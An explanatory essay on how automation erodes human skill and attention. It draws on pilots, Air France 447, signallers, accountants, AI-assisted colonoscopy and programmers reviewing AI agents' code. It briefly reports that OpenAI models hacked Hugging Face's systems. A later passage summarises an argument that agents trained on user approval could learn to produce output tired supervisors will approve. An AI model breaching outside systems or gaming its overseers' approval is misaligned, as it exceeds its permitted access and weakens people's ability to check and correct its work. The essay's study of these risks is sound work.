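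Watching is no easier, as experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot look out for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do it for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. The company probably bought the computer because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, so he can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

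Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a company could automate its plant and see no harm until the former manual operators retired. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

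She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Running the process manually also gave the operators some practice, though she did not say whether they ran the plant well.

The paper cites experiments and studies of plants, but it does not estimate how quickly skills fade or how often that causes an accident. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond machines to training, procedures and design. These remedies often treat people's variability as a defect, even though they rarely work without it. Bainbridge had made a similar point about training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply the intelligence.

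Automation bias, or trusting a machine without checking it, can arise without any loss of skill. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only instruments; others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it were more likely to miss it than those without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though their instruments contradicted it. The students had no long experience of flying, so even newcomers can make these errors.

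### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because the autopilot does most of their flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All of them had practised flying from basic instruments early in their training, without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer. Only two still practised this at least sometimes with both turned off.

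The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. On the way into the airport, they flew 48 course assignments without either aid, and only one pilot strayed off course, on one assignment. They made more speed and altitude errors than with the autopilot, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route, and had them navigate by radio beacons. All but one could still tune the equipment. But seven missed by a wide margin the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

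Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that identify instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots said that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter gave a false height, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although the flight director was still guiding them correctly. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off four or more times, and one did so 13 times.

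An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes during the flight what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who stop following the flight when the computer is in control may lose the ability to follow it unaided. The study had 16 pilots and one session each, so it is equally possible that some people are both more easily distracted and worse at navigation.

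The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show how much they had forgotten. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots and tested them before and after four months without flying. They found the same pattern. Control of the aircraft lasted well, while memory for procedures and awareness of position got much worse.

Hand-flying skills may also fade more than the 747 study suggests. Casner's team counted an error only if a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or off the scale of the course indicator. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann measured smaller deviations as 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

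Neither study tests Bainbridge's fear about the next generation. The 747 pilots had all already mastered manual flying, and Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply if airlines taught less of it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators' account, in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), is more complicated than the common claim that the crash proves automation has made pilots forget how to fly.

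The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Recovery required lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not recognise the stall either. Like the operators Bainbridge had described, he had to take over a process in trouble without having seen how it got there.

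BEA found that neither copilot had any training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at about 10,000 feet and knowing that the warning was coming. Crews did not fly by hand at cruising height in normal service, so they could not learn to do so on the job. The investigators therefore described a skill that the airline had never taught the copilots, rather than one they had lost.

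Parts of the report come closer to describing deskilling. BEA wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills". It also cited an internal Air France review of other accidents and incidents, which found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots flew poorly and that pilots had lost a notable amount of general aeronautical knowledge. The review judged the airline's pilots more broadly and did not test these two. When investigators published an earlier report, The Irish Times' *Air France pilots who crashed lacked training, report finds* said it would strengthen critics' view that manual flying skills had waned.

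The investigators also gave reasons that had little to do with skill. According to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, they attributed the excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock, which the lack of training made worse. The crew received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director repeatedly disappeared and came back, and may have led the copilot to hold the nose up. Simply teaching pilots to trust the flight director more or less would not solve both this problem and the one Casner found, because Casner's pilots ignored a correct flight director and this copilot may have trusted a misleading one.

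The stall warning was misleading too. It switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could stop while the aircraft was deeply stalled and start again when the copilot lowered the nose. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose. Crews on earlier flights with similar faults had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, and the BEA thought that other pilots might fail to react, just as these two had failed to.

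A lower French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but in May 2026 an appeal court convicted both and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The accusations included Air France's failure to provide training for iced-up probes and Airbus's failure to warn airlines urgently enough. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The conviction concerns the companies' conduct and does not settle whether automation had eroded the pilots' skills.

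### Rules on manual flying

The crash led to changes in pilot training. Since 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator, and flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and on instrument arrivals and departures. European rules have required training in preventing and recovering from loss of control since 2016. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary passenger flights when conditions are suitable, but sets no minimum number of hours.

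These rules address the gap that BEA found, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work. Fatal losses of control are too rare for a few years of accident figures to show whether the rules prevent them. The content of the training probably matters more than the requirement to train. In the 747 simulator, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggested that such training might cover only a few familiar failures. BEA warned that pilots who know the scenario in advance do not learn how they react to surprise.

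In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Airlines could find out from their flight recorders. They could then use simulator tests with unexpected faults to compare pilots who often fly by hand with those who rarely do.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

Railway signallers have worked with automation for decades. Automatic route setting sets routes from the timetable and determines which train goes first when two need the same track. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson used a simulator to compare this system with two simpler methods. With "auto-routes", the equipment keeps sending trains along a fixed path until the signaller changes it. With manual control, the signaller sets every route.

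Six signallers with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box used each of the three methods in a simulator for half an hour. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how closely the trains kept to the timetable.

| Method | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Timetable score |
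|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic route setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Manual | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

Automatic route setting gave the lightest workload and the best average score. Its scores also varied least between signallers, though two of the six did better with auto-routes. After the closure, workload rose most steeply with automatic route setting, as Bainbridge would have predicted, because the signallers suddenly had to get involved. Even then, they rated their workload lower than when they worked by hand during normal running.

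In *Understanding is key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied trust in automation by observing experienced signallers at four control centres. The signallers often steered the signalling software with "reminders", safety devices that block a signal or a piece of track. They had to work out what the software was about to do before they could prevent it. According to Balfe and colleagues, earlier research had found that the software's complexity limited signallers' understanding of it and their ability to work with it.

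The earlier research also found that automation did not reduce workload during disruption, but in the simulator it did. The simulated disruption was mild, with one platform closed for 15 minutes, and the researchers deliberately limited the telephone calls that make real disruption demanding.

None of this shows that signallers had lost skill. They scored worst when working by hand, but setting every route takes time, and an expert who had never used automation might have scored no better. The simulator also gave only one score for each run, so the researchers could not tell how well anyone coped after the closure. If signallers get worse at rerouting trains, the first result should be delays, because the interlocking, a separate system, prevents them from setting conflicting routes. The interlocking does not replace their local knowledge of the people who use level crossings.

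### The accountants who could not do without their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Esko Penttinen and colleagues, describes a clearer example of lost skill at an accounting firm. The firm did the books for other companies, including their fixed assets, such as machines and buildings that lose value over several years. Software had taken over part of this work. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves.

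The basic calculation is easy. If the loss is spread evenly, a machine that costs €12,000 and lasts five years loses €2,400 in value each year. The calculation becomes harder when a client buys a machine mid-year, sells it early or decides it will last longer than expected. An accountant who has always let software handle such changes may not know which figures to alter, or notice that a total is wrong.

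Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss of expertise as a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. This made them less able to work without it, so they relied on it even more. Managers became complacent too. As long as the software kept producing accounts, neither group had much reason to notice the loss, although the accountants were still responsible for the results.

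This case study covered one firm and reconstructed the decline after it had happened, so it cannot show how common such losses are or how quickly they occur. But it is better evidence than complaints about declining standards, because the software was withdrawn and the accountants had to attempt the work without it.

The accountants did recover. An earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), described how the loss came to light and how the firm dealt with it. Much of the missing knowledge was explicit. Textbooks and accounting standards explain how to value a machine, and an accountant who is unsure can usually stop and look it up. The copilots of Air France 447 had too little time for that, because their plane left the range of safe flight in less than a minute.

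### Which skills are worth keeping

Flying became far safer during the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated the risk of death at one in 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968–1977. Better engines, weather forecasts and training also contributed, and some of the most useful devices, such as those that warn of high ground ahead, leave the flying to the pilot. Still, that record is hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill serious enough to outweigh the gains in safety.

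Automation can make flying safer while making pilots worse at handling emergencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews flying entirely by hand would crash on 10 flights in a million. An autopilot prevents those crashes but hands back control in an emergency on 100 flights in a million. Practised pilots would crash on one in 100 of those flights, or one in a million overall. Pilots who are out of practice would crash on one in 20, or five in a million overall. An airline with out-of-practice pilots would then have half as many crashes as before it automated, but five times as many as it would with practised pilots. Comparing accident totals before and after automation would show the improvement, but not that practice could have prevented four of the five remaining crashes.

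Automation can also help during an emergency. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which pilots planned further ahead when the autopilot flew the aircraft, apparently because it left them free to think.

Some skills can safely disappear, such as navigating by the stars, which airline crews no longer need to do. Navigating by radio beacon is a harder case. Satellite navigation has replaced beacons for most purposes, and the FAA has been switching many of them off, but it is keeping a smaller network in case satellite signals fail. That backup would be less useful if pilots could not navigate by beacon.

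Bainbridge argued that which skills matter depends on how quickly a failure develops and whether the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response must also be automatic, because even a well-practised person cannot react in time. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Practice matters most between these extremes, when a person has time to act but not to relearn the job or fetch an expert. An aircraft in flight cannot stop while the crew reads a manual, so pilots need to keep practising for loss of airspeed. Signallers can usually hold trains while they think, though a long hold causes other problems.

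The accountants had time to regain their skill, so by this test alone they could have let it go. But they also had to answer for the software's results, and they got no warning of an error in a client's accounts as pilots do when an autopilot disconnects. They needed to know enough to recognise a wrong value for a client's machine, even if they did not work out every value by hand.

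## Doctors who examine patients with AI assistance

Doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel have to catch whatever the software misses, much as the accountants were still responsible for figures that software had calculated.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while watching the bowel wall on a screen. The doctor is looking for polyps, which are growths on the wall, and especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Removing an adenoma during the examination can prevent the cancer.

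Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, are usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommended minimum rate of 25% and an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas.

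Doctors miss some adenomas because a fold hides them from the camera, and others because they don't notice them on the screen. AI helps only with the second kind. The software analyses the picture in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still has to steer the camera over the whole wall of the colon and decide whether each box marks a real growth.

### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

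*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

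The main comparison used 1,443 examinations, all done without AI. The doctors did 795 of them in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in roughly three months afterwards. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres and was still lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

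The study used only unassisted examinations because results with the AI on depend on both the doctor and the software. A doctor who had become much less observant could still have a good detection rate if the software pointed out the polyps. Switching the AI on or off by date also prevented doctors from turning it off for patients they expected to be easy.

Detection rates did not fall for the most worrying growths. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (larger or more abnormal ones) per examination both before and after the AI arrived, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

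### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this workload could have lowered detection, because busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which they could have used to check this.

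The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for both differences, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

With the AI software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully both with and without AI.

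One centre also had a large influence on the result. Its rate started at 39.7% and fell by 12 percentage points, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average even if nothing has changed. At the other three centres together, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, so Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use hardly applies. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. Rogelberg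 (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, was surprised by the result and also suspected over-reliance.

### When the loss would outweigh the gain

Suppose AI raises the detection rate by *G* points when it is on, compared with what the same doctors used to achieve alone, and that having worked with it lowers their rate by *L* points when it is off. If a share *u* of examinations is unassisted, the average rate changes by

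*(1 − u)G − uL*.

Patients are worse off overall when *u* is greater than *G/(G + L)*.

The Polish study gives *L* = 6, but estimates of *G* vary widely. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. On that figure, the loss outweighs the gain only if more than 57% of examinations are unassisted. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a smaller gain of 2.2 points, based on 17,604 examinations in routine practice. That gain lowers the threshold to 27%, and about 31% of the examinations in that study were unassisted.

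The trials may also have overstated the gain. Budzyń and colleagues pointed out that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, their unassisted examinations in a trial are a poor guide to how well they did before they used AI. If the doctors had already lost 6 points, a gain of 8.1 points over their reduced rate is a gain of only 2.1 over their original rate, and the threshold falls from 57% to 26%.

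A large American study mostly avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared veterans' hospitals randomly selected to receive AI devices with other hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 hospitals received the devices and 97 served as the comparison. Over more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 points where hospitals adopted the AI and fell slightly elsewhere, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. With *G* = 4, the threshold is 40%.

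A hospital that always has the AI on is well below any of these thresholds, and the loss of skill would matter mainly when the equipment failed. A hospital that lets its doctors choose whether to use the AI may be near or above them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had that choice turned the AI on in 52% of examinations, leaving 48% unassisted.

This calculation treats all adenomas as equally important, but the extra ones that AI finds are mostly tiny. In the study of routine practice, AI did not increase detection of advanced adenomas. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, says it is still unclear whether finding more tiny polyps reduces deaths from cancer.

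### Norway and Japan

Two later studies did not find the effect seen in Poland. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure did not require a laboratory result.

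| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. After the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients, neither group's later unassisted detection rate differed significantly from its starting level.

Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish loss might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors also don't rule out a smaller loss, of up to about five points. Those doctors had gained nothing from the AI while using it, so they may never have relied on it.

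The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations at one hospital over three years and found no decline in unassisted detection. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. If alternating were enough to cause a decline, this study should have found one too.

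However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The patients in the two kinds of room also seem to have differed, even after matching. The doctors found invasive cancer in 31 unassisted patients but only 16 assisted ones. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* attributed this gap mainly to differences they had not measured. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study reassuring but noted that the study's authors included developers of the AI. The editorial also said that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study was experienced.

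Evidence from other branches of medicine is even scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Radiologists and pathologists also use AI to read images. A hospital could test whether they lose skill by having them read one set of images before they first use AI and a comparable set a year later, both without AI.

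### Lost skill, unacquired skill and deference

People often use "deskilling" for three different problems. A doctor may lose a skill, never acquire it, or have it and still defer to a wrong AI suggestion. The Polish and Norwegian studies looked for skill loss in experienced doctors by comparing their unassisted work before and after they used AI.

Orzeszko and colleagues tested whether doctors who train with AI from the start still learn to search for themselves. They studied six new endoscopists at a Polish hospital, three of whom had trained with AI and three without, and compared the first 1,000 examinations that each did alone without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The researchers thought the AI-trained group might have learned from frequent alerts to examine the bowel more thoroughly.

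This is weak evidence against the worry about trainees. The comparison covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, three in each group, so one naturally observant trainee could account for much of the gap. Randomly assigning many trainees to the two methods, as researchers have done in experiments on programmers, would give a firmer answer.

Doctors can defer to the AI only while it is on. A doctor may remove harmless tissue because the software put a box round it, or pass over a polyp because no box appeared. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* warns that some doctors make the opposite error and dismiss valid alerts. Allan Tucker, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that the Polish study highlighted automation bias. But the study's main result came from examinations with the AI off, when there was no suggestion to accept. The doctors may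 have got into the habit of waiting for boxes and kept it when the AI was off, which would be a lapse of attention that began as deference.

Tucker also described a pressure to defer to the AI that is unrelated to skill. A doctor who overrules the AI and is wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer. More practice without AI would not remove this pressure.

### The polyps that AI does not mark

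A doctor overseeing the software most needs to notice growths that it fails to mark. None of these studies measured that ability directly. A doctor's detection rate without AI includes many easy polyps that the software would have marked, so the rate could fall even if the doctor still caught as many of the difficult ones.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argued that something like this might be happening. Doctors who can rely on the boxes may spend less effort scanning each picture and more on exposing the whole wall and judging what they find. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and says it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the wall.

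Sessile serrated lesions would be a better test of whether doctors lose skill. They can become cancer, and they are often flat and hard to see. AI did not increase their detection in the study of 17,604 examinations, so patients still depend on the doctor to spot them. Budzyń and colleagues left these lesions out of their detection rate to match earlier research. In a published reply to letters, they agreed that the loss could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They also described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

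Hospitals could test doctors' skill at overseeing the software by running it over recordings of examinations from before and after its introduction. Experts would then look for polyps that appeared on the screen but that the software did not mark. If doctors had noticed fewer of these after the software arrived, they would have become worse at the part of the job that it leaves to them.

van de Sande and colleagues recommended regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Practice of this kind would cost patients a little. If AI adds 4 points to the detection rate and a hospital turns it off for one examination in 20, doctors would find adenomas in about two fewer patients out of every 1,000. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations and their rate still fell, so if the AI was the cause,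 practice alone may not be enough to protect the skill.

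## Programmers and researchers who supervise AI agents

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still steers the camera and looks at the bowel wall, but a programmer who uses an AI agent may not write any of the program. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The programmer describes what the software should do, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. The programmer then has to judge whether the result is good enough to use.

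### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged, or added, into the company's shared code. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder gave a higher figure, over 90%, which also counts scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

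Agents now do research too. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction, and it never worked without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic sells Claude and did the measuring itself, so these figures need outside confirmation.

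OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also trying to automate research. In a September 2026 update, it said it had paused some model training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its workforce that gives a better idea of what supervising involves. By August, employees' agents were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of the total in autumn 2025 to 22% the next spring. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working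 week, according to a Russian report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

### Learning a new tool with an assistant

To find errors in an agent's code, a programmer has to understand the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI still acquire that understanding. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They gave a random half an AI chat assistant that could write complete answers on request.

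Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio and could read Trio code and find mistakes in it.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about one such experiment in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

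The two groups differed most in their ability to find mistakes, which is probably the skill that someone checking an agent's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and having to fix them.

They also watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
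|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

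The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn, and that doing so takes only a few more minutes than handing over the whole job. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to each way of working.

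The experiment measured whether people failed to acquire a skill, using a single library and testing them within minutes of the task. It did not examine whether experienced programmers lose what they know. The assistant was a chat program based on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from an agent because they would not have to think about what to ask, which is a reasonable guess that the experiment did not test.

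### Twice the output and less review

Programmers also learn from reading one another's code. At most software companies, a colleague reads a proposed change and comments on it before anyone merges it. The review catches mistakes and teaches both people how the system works, much as the photocopier technicians Orr studied taught one another by talking about odd machines.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this practice at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged changes within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

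The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also grew larger, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, but He and colleagues could link a rise of about 50% to a developer's own use of AI.

Reviewers could not keep up as the number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, and their share rose from about 19% to 84%.

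These figures mean that for every 100 changes the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Despite this, the share of changes that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, often because it caused a problem. Reverts should stay flat if agents write sound code and AI reviewers catch most of the faults. But they can also stay flat when review gets worse, because people don't revert a change for a fault they haven't noticed.

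Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 in every 1,000 changes used to be faulty and that staff noticed and reverted half of them. If 60 are now faulty and staff notice only a third, they still revert 20. The revert rate is the same, but the number of faulty changes left in use has doubled from 20 to 40. NASA's inspection records at Kennedy Space Center were misleading in a similar way.

Other figures from the company are mixed. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no data on whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

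He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower damage is possible. That seems right. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, but when written comments become half as common while each reviewer's load doubles, shallower review is the more likely explanation. The flat revert rate is only weak evidence that this did no harm.

The target may have made things worse, because it counted merged changes and gave no credit for reviewing them. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, people would review less with such a target. But the extra changes would have overloaded reviewers even without the target.

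The pattern at other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have large AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific people may have caused it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time.

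Two studies seem to disagree about how closely projects review changes written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than changes written by people, although projects merged the agents' changes faster. Agents may have received simpler tasks, which would explain the faster merging but not the extra comments.

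### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, that agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them. They base their case on other people's research and Bainbridge's argument about automation.

They point out that nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to watch it work. That person must follow the agent's plans, tools and actions, which appear faster than anyone can read them, while also doing his own job. The agent asks for permission so often that he stops paying attention to what he approves. He also gets out of practice because he no longer does the task himself, and this makes him a worse judge of the agent's next request.

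Finally, if a company trains agents by treating a user's approval as a sign of success, the agents could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as a confident plan that is easy to skim. Supervisors would then find mistakes even harder to notice.

The claim about attention has the best support. Some of Anthropic's teams would need half the week to read all of Claude's output, and reviewers at He's company had twice the load. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, which is automation bias rather than lost skill.

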